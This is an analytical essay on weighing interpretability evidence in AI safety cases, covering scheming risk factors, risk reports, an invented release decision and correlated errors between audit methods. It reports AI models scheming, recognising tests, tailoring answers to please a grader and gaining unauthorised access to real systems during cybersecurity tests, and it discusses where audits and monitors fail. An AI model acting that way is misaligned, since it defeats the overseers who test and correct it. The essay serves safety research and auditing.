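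Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, gave internal evidence a smaller role. They define *scheming* as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, and divide the risk into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes)

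Interpretability could support arguments about a model's alignment, for example by revealing whether the model is trying to tell staged opportunities for misbehaviour from real ones. But Balesni and colleagues considered such arguments too immature to be a core part of a safety case. They relied instead on tests of what the model could do and of the measures for containing it.

With invented factors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Evidence that halves the middle factor halves the risk. But a developer who accepts that no scheming feature exists sets the middle factor to zero, which makes the calculated risk zero however poor the containment measures are. A mistaken premise about a catalogue could therefore make every other safeguard irrelevant to the calculation.

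### What risk reports do instead

Developers now have to make such arguments about real models. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman (2025) explains that the team had planned three independent arguments, about the model's capabilities, its intentions and the company's ability to contain it. None was strong enough. Without monitoring, the model could do a good deal of harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that it had no lasting hidden malice, but the team could not rule out that an unusual context might make it act badly in a single conversation. The containment infrastructure was also unfinished.

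Feature catalogues are also weakest in rare contexts, so a list of features from ordinary text would have done little to close the gap in the second argument. The team instead described nine ways the model might start a catastrophe and defended a few dozen smaller claims relevant to them. They called the result a risk report because in other industries "safety case" implies rigorous methods backed by decades of statistics. By working through real systems, they also learned where an interpretability method they had not been prioritising could strengthen the argument.

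Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised in a similar way. Its analysis of misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight main claims. The third, an absence claim, is that the model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and is unknown to Anthropic. Four smaller claims support it, concerning experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Evidence from inside the model bears mainly on the last claim.

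Anthropic considers each of the four enough to support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. As a fallback, Anthropic argues in the sixth claim that other measures would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. An error in the internal evidence would therefore weaken the case but not defeat it.

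Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It does so because of greater uncertainty after incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

The search for those incidents also shows that a claim that something is absent can be wrong even when the evidence is readable text. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts, and one of those contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

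Finding all four again is a useful check because it gives some idea of how often the search succeeds, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. A catalogue search needs the same kind of check, with many more known cases.

### An invented release decision

The company in the invented example has acted on the auditor's findings about its assistant. It removed the answers that the grader had overrated from the training data, then trained a new version, release candidate 4. It now has to decide whether to release it. A first draft of the safety argument runs as follows:

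1. If the assistant aimed to please its grader, it would have a feature for doing so.
2. The new SAE catalogue contains all of the assistant's features.
3. The labels are accurate enough for a search to find any such feature.
4. A search of 100,000 conversations found none.
5. The assistant therefore does not aim to please its grader.

Only the fourth step reports a measurement. The first step fails if the tendency comes from several neurons that each also serve other functions. The second fails if the SAE has missed a feature, and the third fails if the right feature is labelled "deferential tone".

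The company also has reason to distrust the argument because it would have cleared candidate 3, which clearly tailored its answers. When the auditor retrained the SAE for that model, the new catalogue had no feature for pleasing the grader.

A better argument starts with the narrower claim that, in ordinary conversation over the next six months, candidate 4 will rarely tailor its answers to a grader at users' expense. The company excludes coding from the claim because its evidence there is poor, and it does not offer the assistant for coding. The table shows the support for the claim, using invented values.

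| Evidence | Versions | Defeaters | Reopened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: on 4,000 new prompt pairs, the gap between grader prompts and others is 2 points, against 27 for candidate 3 | Candidate 4; prompt set B | The assistant recognises the test; real users ask different things | Further training; a confirmed case in live use |
| Training: the company removed 12,000 overrated answers | Training data, version 9 | Other overrated answers remain | A new grader or new training data |
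| Monitoring: two monitors together catch 182 of 200 bad transcripts | Monitors 3 and 4, retested on candidate 4 | Live conversations differ from the test set | A missed incident; a new language or tool |
| Internal search: no confirmed sign of the tendency; the same procedure finds 9 of 20 planted flaws | Catalogue 5 (layer 20, seed 3); label set 2 | Real flaws are harder to find than planted ones; labels hide a relevant feature | A suspicious new entry; new labels; a lower detection rate |

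The main claim relies on the behavioural evidence. Running candidate 3 on the same prompts shows that the test can detect the problem. The internal search adds limited support, and the company can estimate how much.

### How much a clean search is worth

Let p be the probability that the assistant has the flaw, given all the other evidence. Let d be the share of flawed models in which the search finds the flaw, and f the share of sound models in which it raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability:

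p′ = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

To estimate d, the company plants the tendency in 20 models. It trains them on demonstrations of the flaw instead of documents describing it, because AuditBench found that document-trained models are easier to audit. It keeps only models that pass the behavioural tests, since the search could otherwise score well by finding flaws the company would have caught anyway. The search succeeds on 9 of the 20 models, so d is 0.45. It raises false alarms on 2 of 20 models with no planted flaw, so f is 0.1.

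If the other evidence leaves a 10 percent chance of the flaw, a clean search lowers it to 6.4 percent. But twenty models are a small sample, and the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 26 percent, which would lower the chance only to 8.4 percent. The first draft in effect assumed a detection rate of 100 percent, which would have reduced the chance to zero.

Accidental flaws may also be harder to find than these planted ones, so the company should also work out what it would decide without the internal search. If it would release the assistant at 10 percent, the search is only extra support. If it would release at 6.4 percent but not at 10, the decision depends on the search, and reviewers should examine it as closely as the behavioural tests.

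### Expiry and reopening

When an event in the last column of the table occurs, only the evidence it affects needs to be reviewed again. Further training of the assistant affects nearly all of the evidence.

If a new SAE merely lacks an entry that the old one had, the release can continue. If it has a new entry that looks suspicious, the auditor should treat the entry as a lead and test it within a fixed time, say two weeks. The main claim is reopened if testing finds tailored answers in ordinary conversation, whatever the entry's label. Relabelling entries doesn't affect the behavioural tests, but it may change how many planted flaws the search finds, so the company has to measure d again.

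The argument should also expire on a set date, because some changes go unnoticed. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months and, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), now also aims to publish more separate reports on model behaviour. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that when a business builds on another company's model, the supplier may update the model without notice. The business could run a fixed set of prompts every day and treat an unexplained change in the answers as a reason to reopen the argument.

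### Standards for auditing the evidence

A reviewer also needs to know whether the company carried out its internal search properly. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared standards. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. A company that cited either of the first two studies would have had no warning of this from peer review.

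Lan and colleagues propose guidelines that include a check for *absorption*, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one appears to cover. A feature for flattery might be inactive when the model flatters a teacher, because another feature covers teachers. To detect this, auditors should measure how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and intervene to find out why it is inactive in the remaining cases. Lan and colleagues also ask researchers to report unfavourable results and to run their methods on random models.

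The proposed software would record the assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption proved false, the software would mark the claims that depended on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. For the invented assistant, if the labels were corrected, the software would flag the internal search but not the behavioural result.

The proposal is sensible but still a plan. Lan and colleagues have yet to recruit users for the platform on which researchers would develop the standards, and they warn against trusting an audit system before people have tested it. Their guidelines are also general. They require an auditor to check how often a feature misses its concept but set no acceptable rate, though Mahale's filability rule shows that researchers can propose definite thresholds. Lan and colleagues intend the guidelines as minimum requirements, since passing a checklist can create a false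 sense of rigour.

### Can revisable evidence support a safety claim?

Engineers in other industries do not require safety evidence to be permanent, though a critic might object that evidence which may change next month is too weak a basis for a release decision. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues explain that a traditional safety case covers a system from the start of development until it goes out of service, and that its writers keep revising it. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on the moment of release and, in one case, for proposing to turn safety arguments into fixed standards.

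This answers only part of the objection. Engineers revise a safety case when the system changes or when they learn something new about it, but a feature catalogue can change because someone used a different seed, even if the model is the same. The company could measure this variation by training five SAEs with different seeds for each planted model and recording how often the whole search succeeds. That rate might be steady even if few individual features recur. If it ranged from 4 to 12 successes out of 20, the company should rely on the lowest figure or stop citing the search.

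Feakins and colleagues also criticize current AI safety cases for treating a system as safe because its developers can't find anything wrong with it, and this criticism applies to the rebuilt argument too. By contrast, an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. The company's removal of overrated answers is a small step in that direction. A better grader would be a larger step because it would address the cause of the problem.

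They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A table of versions and defeaters could easily become this. To prevent it, the company should name a person to watch for each reopening event. It should also decide in advance how to respond, such as by halting new sign-ups until the tests are complete.

### Should interpretability carry any weight?

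Some critics would leave internal evidence out of the safety case altogether. Researchers often assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as largely untested. The best tools in AuditBench did not use the model's internals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) holds that interpretability findings can suggest tests of a safeguard but cannot certify a model's overall safety. A developer who accepts all this could still use features to decide what to test, then base the release decision entirely on the test results.

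Internal evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, so an impressive result might lend a weak case more authority than it deserves. A reviewer who sees only a written summary can't rerun an SAE or check its labels. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report itself. For the 2025 pilot, by contrast, Bowman says METR could request information from many parts of the company.

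These are good reasons to keep the main claim independent of the catalogue, as the rebuilt argument does, but not to give internal evidence no weight. Hardly anyone would ignore a confirmed internal finding that the assistant was deceiving users, and if such a finding would count against release, a clean result must count at least slightly in favour. In the formula, a clean search leaves the probability unchanged only when d equals f, meaning the search flags flawed and sound models equally often. That may be true of some SAE searches, and experiments with planted flaws can show which ones.

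Behavioural evidence also has a serious weakness. Joshi and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone can't verify what developers are now expected to show under AI laws, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If the assistant recognised the prompts about graders, the company would lose its main evidence. If that raised the chance of the flaw to 50 percent, an internal search that found no sign of the flaw would lower it only to 38 percent, which is far too high for a release. The company would have to design tests that the assistant does not recognise, or restrict what the assistant can do until such tests exist.

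## What agreement between methods costs and how much it proves

A company whose internal search misses many flaws can run a second search with a different method and check whether the results agree. When both methods flag a flaw, that may be much stronger evidence than a flag from one, or barely stronger, depending on whether the methods make the same mistakes.

### Two alarms instead of one

Suppose that each of two methods detects a real problem 60 percent of the time, and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is no problem. These numbers are invented. The *likelihood ratio* of an alarm is its probability if the problem is real divided by its probability if it isn't:

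0.60 / 0.10 = 6

Multiplying the odds of a problem by this ratio gives the new odds. If the chance of a problem was 10 percent, the odds were 1 to 9. One alarm raises them to 6 to 9, a chance of 40 percent.

If the methods err independently, both detect a real problem 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both raise a false alarm 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The likelihood ratio of agreement is then

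0.36 / 0.01 = 36

and the chance of a problem rises to 80 percent.

If half of each method's false alarms occur in the same cases, joint false alarms happen 5 percent of the time, while joint detections stay at 36 percent. The ratio between them falls to 7.2, and the chance of a problem falls to 44 percent. The second method then raises that chance by 4 percentage points over the first method alone, instead of 40.

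The table applies these rates to 1,000 suspected problems, of which 100 are real.

| What counts as a finding | Real problems found | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from the first method | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Alarms from both methods | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| An alarm from either method | 84 | 171 | 135 |

If the two methods' errors are independent, requiring both methods to agree lowers the detection rate from 60 to 36 percent. Accepting a detection from either method raises it to 84 percent, but also raises the false alarm rate from 10 to 19 percent.

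Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, explain that multiplying likelihood ratios in this way is legitimate only if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other both among cases where the hypothesis is true and among cases where it is false. Using different equipment or theories doesn't guarantee this. Without such independence, two findings can each support a conclusion but jointly count against it. In their example, which they admit is contrived, half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The murderer has blond hair and type A blood, and each of these traits occurs in 60 percent of the La Jolla suspects and 40 percent of the others, so either clue alone points to La Jolla. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 percent of the others, so the two clues together point away from it.

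### Robustness and its imitation

Philosophers call a result *robust* if several independent methods produce it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives a simple reason to value robustness. An argument that depends on a chain of three steps, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, fails about 27 percent of the time. Three independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, all fail only 0.1 percent of the time.

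That calculation assumes independence, and Wimsatt describes a case where scientists wrongly assumed it. Biologists had built 12 mathematical models of group selection, natural selection acting on groups instead of individuals. Nearly all the models implied that group selection rarely matters. Then Michael Wade ran experiments on flour beetles in which it was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection. Wade went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection, so a shared wish for one answer can't explain the agreement. Wimsatt calls such a result *pseudorobust*.

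Agreement between SAEs and transcoders could easily make a finding look more robust than it is, because the two methods are similar. Both learn from the same model's activations, favour descriptions with few active features, and represent concepts as straight directions. They may therefore both split a curved concept into pieces, or merge a colour and a shape into one feature.

Training on the same text can also cause shared errors. Lee and colleagues warn that if profession and gender are strongly correlated in an SAE's training text, a feature linking the two might behave differently on other text. A second SAE trained on the same text would probably learn a similar feature, and the match would wrongly reassure an auditor. Labels can share errors too if one language model writes them for both catalogues.

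Biologists have had this problem with shared samples. In the 1950s and 1960s, several techniques seemed to reveal a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists now think that sample preparation created it. Stegenga and Menon compare this with the 1944 evidence that genes consist of DNA. Oswald Avery and colleagues had six kinds of evidence, including chemical analysis, enzymes and ultraviolet absorption, but all six depended on the same purification procedure. Critics objected that a trace of protein could have survived it. The objection was reasonable, although Avery's conclusion was right. A shared weakness makes agreement less informative, but it doesn't show that the finding is false.

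### Ruling out rival explanations

Complete independence may be the wrong requirement. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that some of the most convincing evidence in science came from very similar experiments. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants to test whether the cause was peculiar to that one, and powdered minerals to test whether it was some living force. The grains moved every time. These experiments shared nearly all their equipment and many possible sources of error, but each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. The physicist Jean Perrin could later cite them as evidence that the liquid's own molecules cause the motion.

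On this account, a new method is worth using if the favoured explanation predicts the same result and a surviving rival predicts a different one. The rivals and tests for the invented finding about feature 4217, "pleasing the grader", might look like this.

| Rival explanation | Test that could rule it out |
|---|---|
| The direction is an accident of the seed | Train another SAE from a different seed |
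| The preference for sparsity created the unit | Look for the same distinction with a probe or in the neurons |
| The feature only detects the word "grader" | Use prompts that describe a grader without the word |
| The feature reflects the text, not what the model learned | Run the method on a copy of the model with random weights |
| The model doesn't use the direction | Remove the subspace and measure the behaviour |

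A new seed tests only the explanation in the first row. Ten new seeds test it more thoroughly but leave the other four explanations as plausible as before. An auditor who reports that "ten SAEs agree" may therefore have less evidence than one who reports a match in one other SAE and a successful intervention.

Stegenga and Menon agree with Schupbach that independence doesn't account for all the confidence scientists place in agreement. They still argue that independence guarantees some increase in support, but admit that experimenters often can't tell whether it holds. Schupbach's test is easier to apply because an auditor only has to name a rival explanation and say what it predicts. But the test can't protect against a rival nobody has thought of, such as the assumptions Wade found in the models of group selection.

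Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for experiments like Brown's but thinks it fails for many comparisons between theoretical models. If several models of an epidemic predict that a treatment will work, its success in the real world doesn't by itself explain why they predict it. The explanation must also include the models being good enough to track the real world, and Harris argues that the account can't be applied when the models make incompatible assumptions about that world. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, likewise holds that agreement between derivations confirms nothing about the world unless something connects the models to empirical evidence.

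Feature catalogues fall between these cases. An SAE measures the real network, as an experiment would, but it is also a simplified model of the activations with its own assumptions. A match between two catalogues is therefore open to Harris's objection in a way that an intervention isn't, because an intervention changes the network itself and measures the effect.

Methods can also agree because neither is sensitive to the model. *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model, yet researchers found strikingly similar patterns in the maps for trained and untrained networks. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) therefore requires different explanation methods to give similar explanations of the same model and different explanations of models that differ. Each method should also pass a similar test alone before anyone compares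 it with others. The auditor could apply both methods to the invented assistant and to a copy saved before reinforcement learning. If both methods report "pleasing the grader" in both versions, their agreement doesn't show what that training did.

### When methods disagree or cannot be compared

Stegenga (2009) objects in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that when scientists study a question with several methods, the results usually conflict or are too different to compare. For example, doctors who treated influenza patients concluded that the virus spreads by close contact, while mathematical models, some animal experiments and an outbreak on a grounded aircraft suggested that it can travel through the air. Advice to trust what all the methods agree on doesn't help someone decide which of these results to believe, and Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases.

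Interpretability results can conflict, and they can also be hard to compare. Analysts located one behaviour of GPT-2 small in early or late layers depending on their settings, which is a conflict. A neuron, a transcoder feature and a paragraph from a natural language autoencoder are harder to compare, because someone must first decide what would count as the same finding. Schuster and Boge's formal definition makes that decision explicit by including a function that translates one method's output into the other's format and a limit on how far the results may differ. An auditor who chooses the translation and the limit after seeing the results can make almost any two methods agree.

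*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies to Stegenga that robustness is still an important aim of inquiry. That seems right for feature catalogues. If removing a subspace reduces grader-pleasing in conversation but not in coding, the auditor can investigate that specific conflict and may find that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. Stegenga's point still matters when time is short, because a release decision may be due before anyone has explained the conflict.

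Stegenga also notes that scientists introduce new techniques because the old ones can't detect some things. A finding can be true even if only one method can detect it. This is a serious problem for any rule that accepts only findings on which methods agree.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have measured how often supposedly independent work fails in the same way. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, a given pair should fail together once in a million cases.

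*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and it had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

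Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 percent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults were not confined to one university.

The mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest.

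Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded to them. The original paper covered one application and concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. For interpretability, the result is a warning that separate teams can make the same errors because some concepts are hard for every current method. For example, two teams with different tools might both miss a tendency that the model spreads thinly over many neurons.

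Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Even at the modest rates in the invented example, the company would need a lot of testing to measure how often its methods raise false alarms together. If the joint false alarm rate were 5 percent, 20 sound models would produce no joint false alarms 36 percent of the time. To reject that rate with 95 percent confidence, the company would need to test 59 sound models and see no joint false alarms. Even if the true rate were 1 percent, it would have a 45 percent chance of seeing at least one. The company shouldn't use the ratio of 36 unless it has done such a test.

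Engineers also use disagreement as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and backup procedures allow a safe landing. This safeguard works even if nobody knows which program is right. Similarly, if two methods conflict, a company could keep its current restrictions on a model until someone has explained the conflict.

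### Safety arguments with two legs

A safety case can support one claim with two lines of argument, or *legs*. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) calculates how much a second leg adds to confidence in the claim that a safety system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the situations where it is needed. In one leg, engineers run thousands of tests, and an *oracle* (a person or program that judges each result) finds no failures. This leg is weak if the oracle is wrong. In the other, engineers prove that the software meets its specification, which is weak support for the claim if the specification is wrong.

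In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a 12 percent chance that the claim is false, and both together leave 4.5 percent. That is a substantial improvement, but multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4 percent. The example is also favourable, because it sets the chance that the oracle and the specification are both wrong at 10 percent, while independence would make it 17.5 percent.

In a less favourable example, each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and the chance that both are wrong is 10 percent rather than the 4 percent it would be if they were independent. Testing alone then leaves 7.4 percent doubt, and adding the proof reduces it only to 6.2 percent.

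If the two assumptions are even more strongly linked, a successful proof can slightly lower confidence in the claim. In the model, software always passes a check against a wrong specification but sometimes fails a check against a correct one, so passing makes a wrong specification somewhat more likely. If a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, passing also makes the tests less convincing. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

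The invented company's behavioural tests and internal search both depend on its idea of what pleasing a grader looks like. If the company considered only flattery when it chose its prompts, the behavioural tests will miss an assistant that writes confident but false answers to get a high score, and so will an internal search that uses the same prompts. Asking a different team to write the prompts for the internal search could make the search more valuable than a larger SAE would.

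### What a second method costs

Google DeepMind reports that making Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations. Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, involved about 110 million gigabytes of data and more than a trillion parameters across its tools. Few auditors could afford to repeat either project.

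A catalogue for a single layer takes far fewer resources. Suppose the invented assistant has 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, and the auditor trains an SAE with 65,536 features on 4 billion tokens. By the usual rules of thumb, running the assistant takes about 16 billion operations per token (two per parameter), and training the SAE takes about 3.2 billion (six for each of its 537 million parameters). Storing the activations at two bytes per number takes about 33,000 gigabytes.

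An auditor who keeps the activations used to train a first SAE can train a second from a different seed for about a sixth of the cost. The saving comes from reusing the activations, text and method, which is also why agreement between the two SAEs can rule out very little. Pooling several seeds makes a catalogue more repeatable but doesn't test the assumptions common to all the runs.

People's time may cost more than computing. In the audit of the model with a planted reward-model objective, the two teams with SAEs spent 1.5 and 31 researcher-hours reaching the decisive documents. A second catalogue gives auditors another set of labels to read, and AuditBench showed that an auditor may not use good evidence even when a tool supplies it. Measuring error rates adds to the cost. AuditBench needed 11,648 agent runs to compare its 13 settings on 56 models.

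Writing several independent versions of a program is a rough comparison. Knight and Leveson's students each spent an average of about 48 hours reading the specification, designing the program and debugging it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one, but that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and have revived interest in the technique. AI agents could likewise make second analyses of a network cheaper. But if the same language model plans both analyses, they may share a mistake, as the students' programs did with the angles.

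The least visible drawback of requiring methods to agree is that it discards real discoveries. In the invented example, the first method finds 60 of the 100 real problems, and requiring the second to agree discards 24 of those 60. The losses will fall more heavily on features that are rare or hard for some methods to find, and a hidden objective may be both. An agreement filter would remove most features for two-word phrases, which transcoders find and single neurons don't represent, and probably many features for rare triggers, which may not recur from one seed to the next.

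### A spending rule

Given these costs, it seems better to explore with one cheap method and use a second only to check findings that a decision depends on. With the invented rates, and assuming independent errors, the first method flags 150 of the 1,000 suspected problems. Applying the second method to only those 150 gives the same 45 joint findings as applying it to all 1,000. If ten of the 150 could affect the release, the company needs to check only those ten. It should keep the other 140 on file as unconfirmed leads.

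Checking only some findings with a second method saves money only if that method's cost depends on the number of findings. A new SAE costs the same to train whether the auditor looks up ten features in it or 1,000, but new prompts and interventions can target one finding at a time. Knight and Leveson make a similar recommendation for software. Few projects can afford to duplicate everything, so engineers are more likely to duplicate the functions whose failure would do the most damage.

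The rule also has a drawback, because exploring with one method misses 40 of the 100 real problems, and the second method would have found 24 of those. If the company can explore with both, it should accept leads from either and require further evidence only before acting on them. This matters most when it wants to claim that a problem is absent, because finding nothing with either method is weak evidence if both miss the same kinds of problem.

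For each finding that matters, the company can work out beforehand whether a second method could change its decision. Suppose it will delay the release if the chance of a problem exceeds 50 percent, and the first alarm has raised that chance from 10 to 40 percent. If the methods err independently, a second alarm would raise the chance to 80 percent and no alarm would lower it to 23 percent, so the second method is worth considering. If the methods share half their false alarms, a second alarm would raise the chance only to 44 percent and no alarm would lower it to 35 percent. The company would then release the assistant either way, so it should spend the money on a test that could change its decision, such as removing the subspace or writing prompts the assistant has never seen.
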